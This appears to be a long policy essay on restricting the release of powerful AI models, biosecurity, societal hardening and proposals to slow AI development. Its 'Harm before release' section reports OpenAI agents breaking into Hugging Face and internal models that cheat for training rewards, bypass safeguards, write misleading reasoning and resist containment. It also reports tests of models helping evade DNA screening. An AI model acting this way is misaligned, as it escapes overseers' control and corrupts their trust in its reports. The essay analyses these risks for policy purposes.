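The legal basis is also shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter treated remote access to a model as an export. The export-control bureau had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted its controls on 30 June, less than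 three weeks after imposing them. Few lawsuits move that fast, so an order can have most of its effect before a judge considers whether it is lawful.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help with testing and computing power for research. These offers are sensible, but a company might also make them to avoid another letter.

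### Outside the list and outside the country

Schneier argues that Mythos Preview is probably weaker on specialised software, such as that in medical devices and industrial machines, but that an attacker or defender who knows the equipment well can make up for this. He therefore wants wider access for academics and specialists, including control-systems engineers and people who work on the security of heart devices. He writes that fifty companies can't replace the expertise of a whole research community.

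That argument is quite compatible with restricted release, since it supports a longer and better-chosen list of who gets access rather than publication. A longer list would raise the risk of leaks, especially since universities are usually more open than banks.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worries more broadly that concentrating these capabilities slows down science in general, such as the work of people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. There is little evidence for this so far. Fable 5 gave most scientists most of Mythos's abilities only two months after the Mythos announcement, though anyone whose work touched on biology or AI development got less.

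Other countries have more to complain about. The June order covered every foreigner, including allies who were using Mythos 5 to defend their own networks. When the model became available again, American organisations got it first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its international partners. The Stimson Center concludes that a country that depends on American AI can lose it overnight, and expects some countries to turn to Chinese models instead. In June, those countries would have had to accept a model much weaker at hacking. Since November, they have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro and keep it regardless of what the American or Chinese government decides.

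Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the outsiders with the most access. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. Kelly, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access, and that this raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among US developers.

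Nobody has explained the decision publicly. The US government may have been involved. It reportedly finished its framework for new models in August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unknown in October whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There doesn't seem to be a general ban, because in December the institute published tests of OpenAI's newest models with their safeguards off. Still, it is a bad sign that one of the best independent testers in the world can lose early access and outsiders can't tell who made the decision.

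### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Some analysts told Fortune in April that limited releases had more to do with marketing than with safety. That suspicion dates back at least to GPT-2, and it is reasonable, because announcing that a security product is too powerful to sell can be unusually effective advertising. Anthropic also had investors to consider, since it confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5.

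The usual reply is that a company that wants money doesn't turn customers away. Amodei says that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay. The safeguards on Fable 5 also made it a worse product. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy". The company also says that its new rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days, which helps it investigate misuse, "carries real costs" with customers. These statements come from people with a stake in the company, and nobody outside knows how much revenue it gave up. A company could also lose sales in the spring because of a restriction and win them back later through the publicity. The restriction had costs, but Anthropic didn't necessarily lose money overall.

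Anthropic's motive for restricting Mythos Preview matters less than it seems to. If a company that sells bottled water announces that the local wells are poisoned, its customers should be suspicious, but the way to find out is to test the wells. Epoch AI and the UK institute tested Mythos Preview, and both found a real advance. Whether the restriction was right depends on whether the capability is dangerous and the delay gives defenders useful time.

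A commercial motive affects how much outsiders should believe without checking. The motive matters little for the hacking tests, which others have repeated in some form, but a great deal for claims only the company can verify, such as how much misuse its monitoring catches. It is also a reason to look hardest at restrictions that happen to hurt competitors, as the hidden safeguard did. Leaving the UK institute out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 was therefore unwise even from Anthropic's point of view, because every independent test the company avoids makes the marketing theory a little more plausible.

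### Rules for granting access

Most of the critics who worry about power want to regulate restricted release, not abolish it. The summer's events give some idea of which rules would have helped.

Published criteria would probably have helped most. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners are drafting a scale for jailbreak severity. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A scale that a company proposes after an incident, and that supports the company's position, calls for a little caution, so someone other than the developers should have the final say over it. The government could publish its criteria too. Mayer Brown suggests that the export-control bureau could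 set technical thresholds in a formal control that applies to every developer, instead of writing private letters to one.

Developers could publish their criteria for granting access, such as how many people depend on an applicant's software and whether the applicant can fix it, without naming everyone they admit. Publishing the names would give intruders a list of targets.

Schneier proposes independent audits and mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, such as how often a model raises false alarms. There is little reason to keep these figures secret, because they don't reveal individual flaws. He also wants someone to fund access for academic and civil-society researchers, who couldn't pay for the computing time even if a developer approved them.

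Appeals are more difficult. Conner wants any government restriction to be open to court review and perhaps to a vote of Congress. That would protect a company from the government, but it wouldn't help a hospital that the company turns down. Shevlane's idea of letting an independent body set the rules for access would cover the hospital as well. Either kind of appeal would have to be quick, because with a head start as short as the one for Mythos Preview, an applicant who won after four months would have little left to gain.

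An expiry date would partly solve this problem, because a restriction would end unless somebody gave a new reason to keep it. Conner comes close to proposing one when he says that Congress should let the executive restrict models only temporarily. The right length depends on how soon attackers can get a substitute. Nobody knows that in advance, so it may be better to end a restriction after a particular event than on a set date. For example, once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping ordinary defenders off the list does little good. For Mythos Preview, that happened in early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro became available.

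## Whether the argument holds for biology

Restricting Mythos Preview made sense largely because people can patch software during the delay. The argument is harder to make for biology. A model that helps scientists study viruses could also help someone make a more dangerous virus, and developing a vaccine or treatment might take years.

Some of the six premises are weaker in biology and others are stronger. A head start of a few months protects people much less than it does in software. But far fewer people need the most dangerous functions, so restricting those functions does less harm. Lasting limits on a small set of functions and data therefore suit biology fairly well, but a short delay before general release does not.

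### How biology differs from software

Treatments take much longer to develop than software patches. Anthropic says a serious software flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years from the choice of a biological target to US approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Vaccines can be quicker. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is trying to speed them up through its 100 Days Mission, but 100 days is still a goal.

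Commey's formula for a defender-first window gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The table assumes a seven-month window, about as long as Mythos Preview's, and uses Commey's illustrative rate for how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

| Average time defenders need | Chance that they finish in time |
|---|---|
| 100 days (CEPI's goal) | 74% |
| Nearly 5 months (Commey's example) | 63% |
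| 1 year | 35% |
| 10 years | 4% |

If defenders need ten years, they succeed only about 10% of the time, even with an unlimited head start. So the premise that defenders use the head start is much weaker in biology, at least for new drugs. Faster countermeasures would help far more than a longer head start, and OpenAI's biodefence plan includes them alongside trusted access for defenders. Some other defences, such as early outbreak detection and better ventilation, work against many diseases, so people can improve them without knowing which one is coming.

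A biological attack may also be impossible to reverse. A company can often restore its computers from backups after a break-in, but a contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped. Delaying release by a month may therefore be very valuable even if defenders don't use the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that open release would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points. Each month of delay would then save about 83 lives on average. If the true increase were a hundred times smaller, a month would save less than one life. The value of the delay depends almost entirely on the size of this increase, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

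Leaks are also more serious when the harm is irreversible. Restricting release achieves little if a few skilled groups do nearly all the harm and all of them get access to the model anyway. Biology may be closer to that case than hacking is.

On the other hand, advice about biology, unlike an exploit that works as soon as someone runs it, does nothing until someone carries it out in a laboratory, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. These requirements weaken the premise that the model itself adds serious harm, and they give governments other places to intervene. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis which found that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker. A state programme can mostly get both, so other countries have to deter it instead.

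The last difference is the strongest argument for restriction. Almost every organisation has software to defend, but only a few specialists need help with the most hazardous virology. Restricting that help shuts out few defenders, and access is less likely to leak when few people have it. But the harm grows quickly if the developer blocks too much, as Fable 5's limits on biology requests may have done.

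Permanent restriction is easier to defend in biology than it was for Mythos Preview. Each patch that people install makes it slightly safer to release a hacking model more widely, so a developer can reasonably plan to do so. There may be no similar improvement to wait for in biology. But rivals will match whole general-purpose models anyway, so permanent restriction is better suited to narrow functions and data.

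### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and medical research, on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It helps scientists search the literature and databases, interpret genetic data and plan experiments. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested it on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of its ten attempts at predicting what the sequences do ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. Picking the best of ten makes the model look better than a single attempt would, but a scientist who can check the answers can also pick the best one.

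Access began with business customers in the United States. The form in OpenAI's *Request access* requires an organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and to have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. Whoever submits the form goes through a government ID check.

OpenAI has widened access since then, though never to the general public. In May it began sponsoring developers of biodefence tools and admitted some US and allied government teams (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In June it opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide (OpenAI, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*), and in September it ended the preview stage. Since October it has also sponsored access for academic laboratories, under its plan in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic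 research labs*.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), the company trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions that its ordinary models refuse, while still refusing malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI calls its system of vetted access the "primary safeguard". It monitors for signs of misuse instead of using the real-time filters of public models, and can demand information from a customer or revoke access.

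Vetting customers should work well against impostors and lone attackers, who can't easily invent a research institute with a safety officer, but it is weaker against a dishonest scientist at a real institute. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, and he would probably have passed OpenAI's checks. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five recent cases in which scientists used Claude for research that Anthropic found worrying. The system card gives no figures for rejected applicants or revoked accounts, so outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is.

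In TIME's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, from 24 April, biosecurity researchers cautiously welcomed the release of GPT-Rosalind. James Diggans, who heads policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, said that chatbots' refusals to discuss some questions about viruses frustrated researchers, but "I think it's the right thing to do." Companies had applied those refusals to everyone, so GPT-Rosalind took little away from the public and gave approved scientists something they had not had before, which is quite different from holding back a general model like Mythos Preview.

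Steph Batalis, a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside US institutions, so approval rules could be unfair to scientists abroad. OpenAI's later expansion partly addresses this concern, but a good scientist at a small institute without a compliance office may still not qualify.

Batalis and Diggans both considered the danger less certain in biology than in hacking. Diggans pointed out that a hacking model is easy to test, because it either breaks into existing systems or doesn't. Biological research has many stages and takes longer, so it is less clear whether open release of GPT-Rosalind would lead to harm. Batalis noted that people commit cyberattacks all the time, whereas "we just don't have that same sample size with the biological risks." Neither argued in the article for releasing the model to everyone.

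### How much do models help novices?

The best evidence on premise 1 comes from studies that compare beginners given an AI model with beginners who have only the internet. The results of two large studies from February 2026 seem to conflict.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices hard problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The problems came from eight collections, and some of the novices had access to several leading models from 2025. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though that comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

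The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had leading AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, so refusals by the filters can't explain the result.

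Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and its results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the estimate was still consistent with no effect. People with AI got further through the work, and more of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source.

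Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people get only from experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this explained only part of the difference. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' conversations and notebooks from one of the tasks. The original study had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, but only 29 of them had a workable plan for their last attempt. The others often lacked one because a model had given them bad advice.

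Twelve people succeeded at that task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 with a workable plan. The second figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since the people who got the plan right were perhaps more capable to begin with. Still, it suggests that laboratory skill was a smaller barrier than the headline result implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

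Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that lab inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports both sides. Over 90% of the novices failed, but five people succeeded in eight weeks with no AI and no teacher, and a determined attacker could spend longer.

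Overall, models in 2025 gave beginners a lot of knowledge but only modest practical help. That help has probably grown since, but it may still be limited. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at biology questions but struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than another set of exam questions.

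### The sceptics' reply

MIT Technology Review reported in September that quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough. Their best argument is that restricting one more model changes little, because published papers and public models already supply much of the same help.

OpenAI's own tests give this some support. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model, on tests of virology and of knowledge relevant to biological threats. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on those subjects, and GPT-5.5 Pro uses about ten times as much computing power to answer. Public models have improved since. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest public model scored about 61% on a virology test where experts average 21.6%.

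However, these scores measure a model's knowledge, which the public can't necessarily access. SecureBio ran the virology test with the biology filters off and left out any questions the model refused. So OpenAI is largely restricting access to a model that refuses less, and the value of the restriction depends on how well the refusals on public models work. They didn't work very well in 2025, judging by what Zhang and colleagues' participants reported. That makes restricting GPT-Rosalind look less useful, but it is also a reason to improve the safeguards on public models.

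*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far tests like these are from estimating actual risk. One large gap is that the studies of novices don't show how much a model would help a malicious trained biologist, who already has the practical skills beginners lack. The sceptics are probably right that GPT-Rosalind would have added little for a beginner in April 2026, but their case is much less certain for experts.

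### Restricting data, tools and DNA

Biological work involves physical steps and specialised data, so access can be restricted at several points, including a developer's decision to release a model. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that no single measure is enough and identifies safeguards on models and oversight of companies that make DNA as the two most important.

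Developers can leave dangerous data out of training. The best-known example is Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on the genomes of many kinds of organisms. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so that the model would be worse at dangerous tasks but still useful for most research. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such exclusions slow or deter attackers but don't reliably stop them. Anyone can download Evo 2, and researchers have partly restored the missing ability by training it further on public data.

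The exclusion still has some value, since retraining takes time and skill, and it doesn't disadvantage most users. It may also have removed less capability than people assume. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations.

Tiered access to biological data would address the main weakness of exclusion, which is that the excluded data is public. Most data would stay open, and only the small part most useful for making diseases more dangerous would require an identity check or stay on secure servers. The Evo 2 experiments are indirect evidence for this approach, because the researchers needed the excluded data to restore the missing ability. But nobody can recall data that is already public, so tiers would mainly protect the results of future experiments. They would also make it harder for other scientists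 to check those results, and someone would have to decide which data is dangerous before anyone has misused it.

Managed access applies the same approach to specialised tools. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a system whose developers keep their code and data private and share them with suitable people after a review. This takes fairly little work for a tool with a few dozen likely users. It is less practical for popular design tools, many of which are already free to download. A university laboratory also lacks the staff OpenAI has for vetting users and the means it has for monitoring them.

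AI agents may also make it easier to get around managed access. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version without safeguards came close to the published performance on some tasks and exceeded it on others. If open models become able to do this, withholding a tool's code will achieve little unless its developers also withhold details of how it works.

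Screening DNA orders is different because it works at a physical step. Many attackers would have to buy DNA, and a company can check both the order and the customer before making the DNA. These checks apply whichever model the attacker used, including a stolen or downloaded one, so the spread of AI capabilities weakens screening less than it weakens anything a model developer can do. Restricted models can also improve screening. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first companies in OpenAI's biodefence programme, is testing GPT-Rosalind in a screening system that examines what a sequence does, which could help it catch new designs.

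Gounder finds gaps in the US rules on both DNA screening and dangerous research. AI could also help people evade the screening software. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could help someone get a dangerous order past it. The version without safeguards scored 69.8%, while every version with the full public safeguards refused all the requests. An early version with only the filters switched off refused 2.1% of the requests, and OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. For now, DNA screening depends partly on the best hosted models refusing to help people evade it. Companies that sell DNA have time to make their checks harder to evade, but only until open models become as capable.

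## Those who say restricted access is not enough

Some people think most of the effort should go into defences such as DNA screening. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever developers do, so they want society to be prepared when attackers get them. Others think restricted release comes too late, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. They want to slow or stop AI development. Neither group sees restricted release as the main answer, though some in both would keep it.

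### Toner's adaptation buffer

In her 2025 piece *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argued for preparation. She agreed that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that terrorists would attempt them. But she disagreed that the only remedy is to indefinitely keep such models from spreading, by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. She thought a serious attempt would fail and would also take away a good deal of people's freedom.

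Her argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever the most advanced models are at the time, and training those takes a huge number of chips. A fixed capability is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid, and the cost of developing it keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

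Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could track large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would therefore treat the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer. This is broader than a defender head start, because people can use the buffer without access to a model such as Mythos Preview. Governments can warn the operators of power and water systems about the coming capability, plan for recovery from a large attack, expand DNA screening and stockpile protective equipment.

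Toner also wants to lengthen the buffer, partly through earlier forecasting of dangerous capabilities and limited delay. She approved of the usual pattern, in which the newest models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. She objects to permanent restriction, so her argument hardly applies to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

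She did not promise the buffer would be long enough, and for Mythos Preview it lasted only about seven months. She also worried that someone might find a way to make widely available models much better at hacking, and Moonshot did something close to that with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What hardening involves

Bernardi and colleagues describe AI harm as a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and damage follows. Restricted release acts on the second step. Hardening, which they call adaptation, acts on the last three, on the assumption that the capability has already spread.

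Governments can discourage cyberattacks on a power grid by detecting intruders better and agreeing to prosecute them across borders. Operators can stop attempts from succeeding by using AI to patch flaws and by sharing information about attacks. They can also limit the damage from a successful attack with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

A working backup generator helps a hospital whichever AI model an attacker used, and it also helps after a storm. This kind of hardening therefore protects against more threats than a patch, which removes one flaw, or a restriction, which covers one model.

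The drawback is that society can be slow to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to reduce smoking after people widely understood its harms. They therefore recommend staged release as well, to give society more time. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on their work by proposing a way to measure a society's resilience, which could help a government find out whether it is using that time.

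### A warning measured in months

On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned business leaders about AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). They asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, limit access to critical systems, and rehearse for break-ins.

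The agencies admit that none of these actions is new, and old obstacles to them remain. An organisation may be able to disconnect an unneeded system within a week. But a hospital that could not afford to replace its old scanners last year can't do so now simply because six officials have asked, and the statement offers no money.

Tom Uren took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these capabilities from attackers. That is his inference, since the warning doesn't discuss access to models. He advises preparing for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks governments should therefore spend less effort on export bans and mandatory safeguards and more on securing government and private systems.

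Uren's claim that open weights had made the debate about Mythos moot was premature in June. He conceded that attackers could not simply ask an open model to run a whole campaign. By November he was largely right about hacking at the level of Mythos 5, but the debate starts again with each stronger model. K3.1 Pro doesn't match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, so restricting access to them may still delay attackers.

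In the same newsletter, Uren also defends police operations that shut down criminal hacking services, even though the services often come back. Police disrupted one called Bumblebee in May 2024, and it had reappeared by October. Uren thinks such operations are worthwhile because criminals have to spend time and effort retooling. A restriction that forces attackers to wait six months for a substitute seems worthwhile for much the same reason.

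Aspen Digital has the most practical plan for hardening. It wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful open and closed models, with the software that runs them, worked examples on real code and guidance on checking the results. CISA would also train the people who operate critical infrastructure. Aspen Digital suggests reaching them through a new council within ANCHOR-CI, an advisory body the government announced in July, and through existing local volunteer groups and security clinics.

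Aspen Digital points out that defenders have some natural advantages: legitimate access to their own systems, plenty of computing power and far more people than the attackers. But these advantages help little without trained staff, and ANCHOR-CI's councils had no members when Aspen Digital proposed the plan.

### Does hardening need restriction?

Restriction and hardening would compete if each took time, money or access from the other. Suppose, for example, that a hospital needs 12 months to secure its network, and attackers could get a dangerous model either immediately or after a seven-month restriction.

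| What happens | How long the hospital is exposed |
|---|---|
| Open release, and the hospital starts work at once | 12 months |
| Restriction, and the hospital starts work at once | 5 months |
| Restriction, but the hospital waits until it ends | 12 months |
| Restriction, but the hospital can't start without the model | 12 months |
| Restriction, and the hospital never does the work | Indefinitely, from month 7 |

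The restriction helps only if the hospital starts work while it lasts. It has no benefit if a defender is complacent, or needs the model and can't get access. But most of what the Five Eyes agencies recommend doesn't require advanced AI. A hospital can remove old accounts and test its backups without Mythos Preview, so for most of these measures the two policies work well together.

Restricting models and helping defenders conflict more when defenders need to search their own code for flaws, because the best tool for that may be the restricted model. The US export order, which took Mythos 5 away from defenders, was the worst case. Aspen Digital's criticism of the government's priorities is fair, but a government can do both.

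Hardening depends on delay more than its supporters sometimes admit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman went further and said that developers might have to slow AI itself to "give ourselves enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Harm before release

That break-in, by a model OpenAI never meant to release, is the clearest evidence that limits on outside access are not enough. Axios reported similar worries among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in November. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the companies' newest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests.

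Two features of current models especially worry researchers. More capable models are better at cheating to earn their training rewards, and they sometimes bypass their safeguards to do it. The newest models also write down less of the reasoning that researchers have relied on reading, and what they do write is sometimes misleading. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

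People inside the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop outsiders from misusing the models, but the companies would still be using them. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, so a badly behaved model could do a lot of damage there even if no customer ever used it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some employees conclude that the companies should stop training new models altogether.

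Mills relies on unnamed sources and does not say how many employees share these fears, and some insiders think the problem is fixable. However, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei has since confirmed part of Mills's report.

Hardening protects people from the risk of losing control of AI somewhat better than restricted release does, because a well-defended company is harder for any intruder to break into, including an escaped AI agent. But Toner said her argument did not cover that risk. People have long experience with the misuse of new technologies, she wrote, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

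### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the "option to buy time".

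They asked for government help because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Every company may be safer if all slow down, but one that slows down alone loses customers and influence to the rest. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless called on the companies to immediately agree among themselves on a common pace. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers describe coordinated slowing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

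In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that helps to build its successor, and rules for the overall pace of progress. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases.

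The most specific part is the speed limit, for which Amodei recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though it may lengthen this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The six-week delay Anthropic announced the same day applies to the first stage of training its next model.

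The length of the wait could make a large difference. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, each model could help build its successor for 88% of that time. With a 60-day wait, this falls to 50%, and with a 90-day wait, to 25%. The company could still use older models during the wait, so progress would continue, but the latest improvements would feed into the next model more slowly.

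In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

### Can anyone enforce a slowdown?

People usually compare restricting AI to controlling nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that controlling the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and could be enforced only because the weapons need enriched uranium. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* adds that the nonproliferation treaty did not stop the spread. But a treaty that slows the spread may still be worth having.

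Toner's distinction between preventing the spread of AI capabilities and slowing the leading developers supports the case for slowing. Nobody can track every computer able to run last year's model, but training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are much easier to find. She considers export controls and agreements between the United States and China more promising for slowing development. The difficulty of enforcement is therefore a stronger objection to permanent nonproliferation than to a slowdown among the largest developers.

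Chips don't solve the whole problem, because a company can improve a model a great deal without training a new one from scratch, as Moonshot did. A waiting period is also hard to check from outside, because a violation looks like ordinary work on a company's own servers. That is a good reason to use Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's, but a foreign company might not let them in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic was right to warn people in June but understated the barriers to control.

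### Rivals, lost benefits and regulatory capture

If American companies slow down alone, Chinese ones may catch up, which would also weaken restricted release. Suppose open models are seven months behind and the leading companies lose three months of progress while everyone else carries on. The gap would shrink to four months, giving defenders a shorter head start on the next dangerous capability. It would shrink less if the followers depend on distilling the leaders' models. Slowing down together would avoid this problem, which is why Amodei wants talks with China, though he would keep the export controls.

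Delay can also harm people. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a few months' delay could lead to many deaths. During a slowdown, people would keep the models they already have but wait longer for anything only the next model can do.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big laboratory can absorb, but that they don't work for the many small custom models businesses use. Axios replies that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and change them.

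Sacks has a point about audits, but a law could exempt companies that don't train leading models. His charge is weaker against the waiting period, because the wait most hurts whichever company has the best model. He also prefers to leave safety to the developers and told an interviewer in September that the fears were "becoming a panic", as CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports.

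Other critics distrust Amodei for the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous and wants regulation, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide its pace. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic meant its call for a way to slow down. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The six-week delay is weak evidence against his view.

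The proposals have had little effect so far. OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's second essay, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. In early December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

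### The three strategies compared

| | Restricted release | Hardening society | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Most attackers can't soon get a substitute, and defenders use the delay | Defences can improve before attackers do much harm | The main rivals will slow down too, and others can check |
| How soon it works | On the day of the decision | Within weeks for simple steps, after years for old equipment | At once in one company, much later across countries |
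| Who must cooperate | One developer and its chosen users | Thousands of organisations, and someone to pay | All leading developers and their governments |
| How it fails | The model leaks, or a rival publishes an equal one | Repairs come too late, or poor organisations never make them | A rival carries on, or a company cheats in secret |
| Help against an unreleased model | Almost none | Some | The most, if it starts before training |

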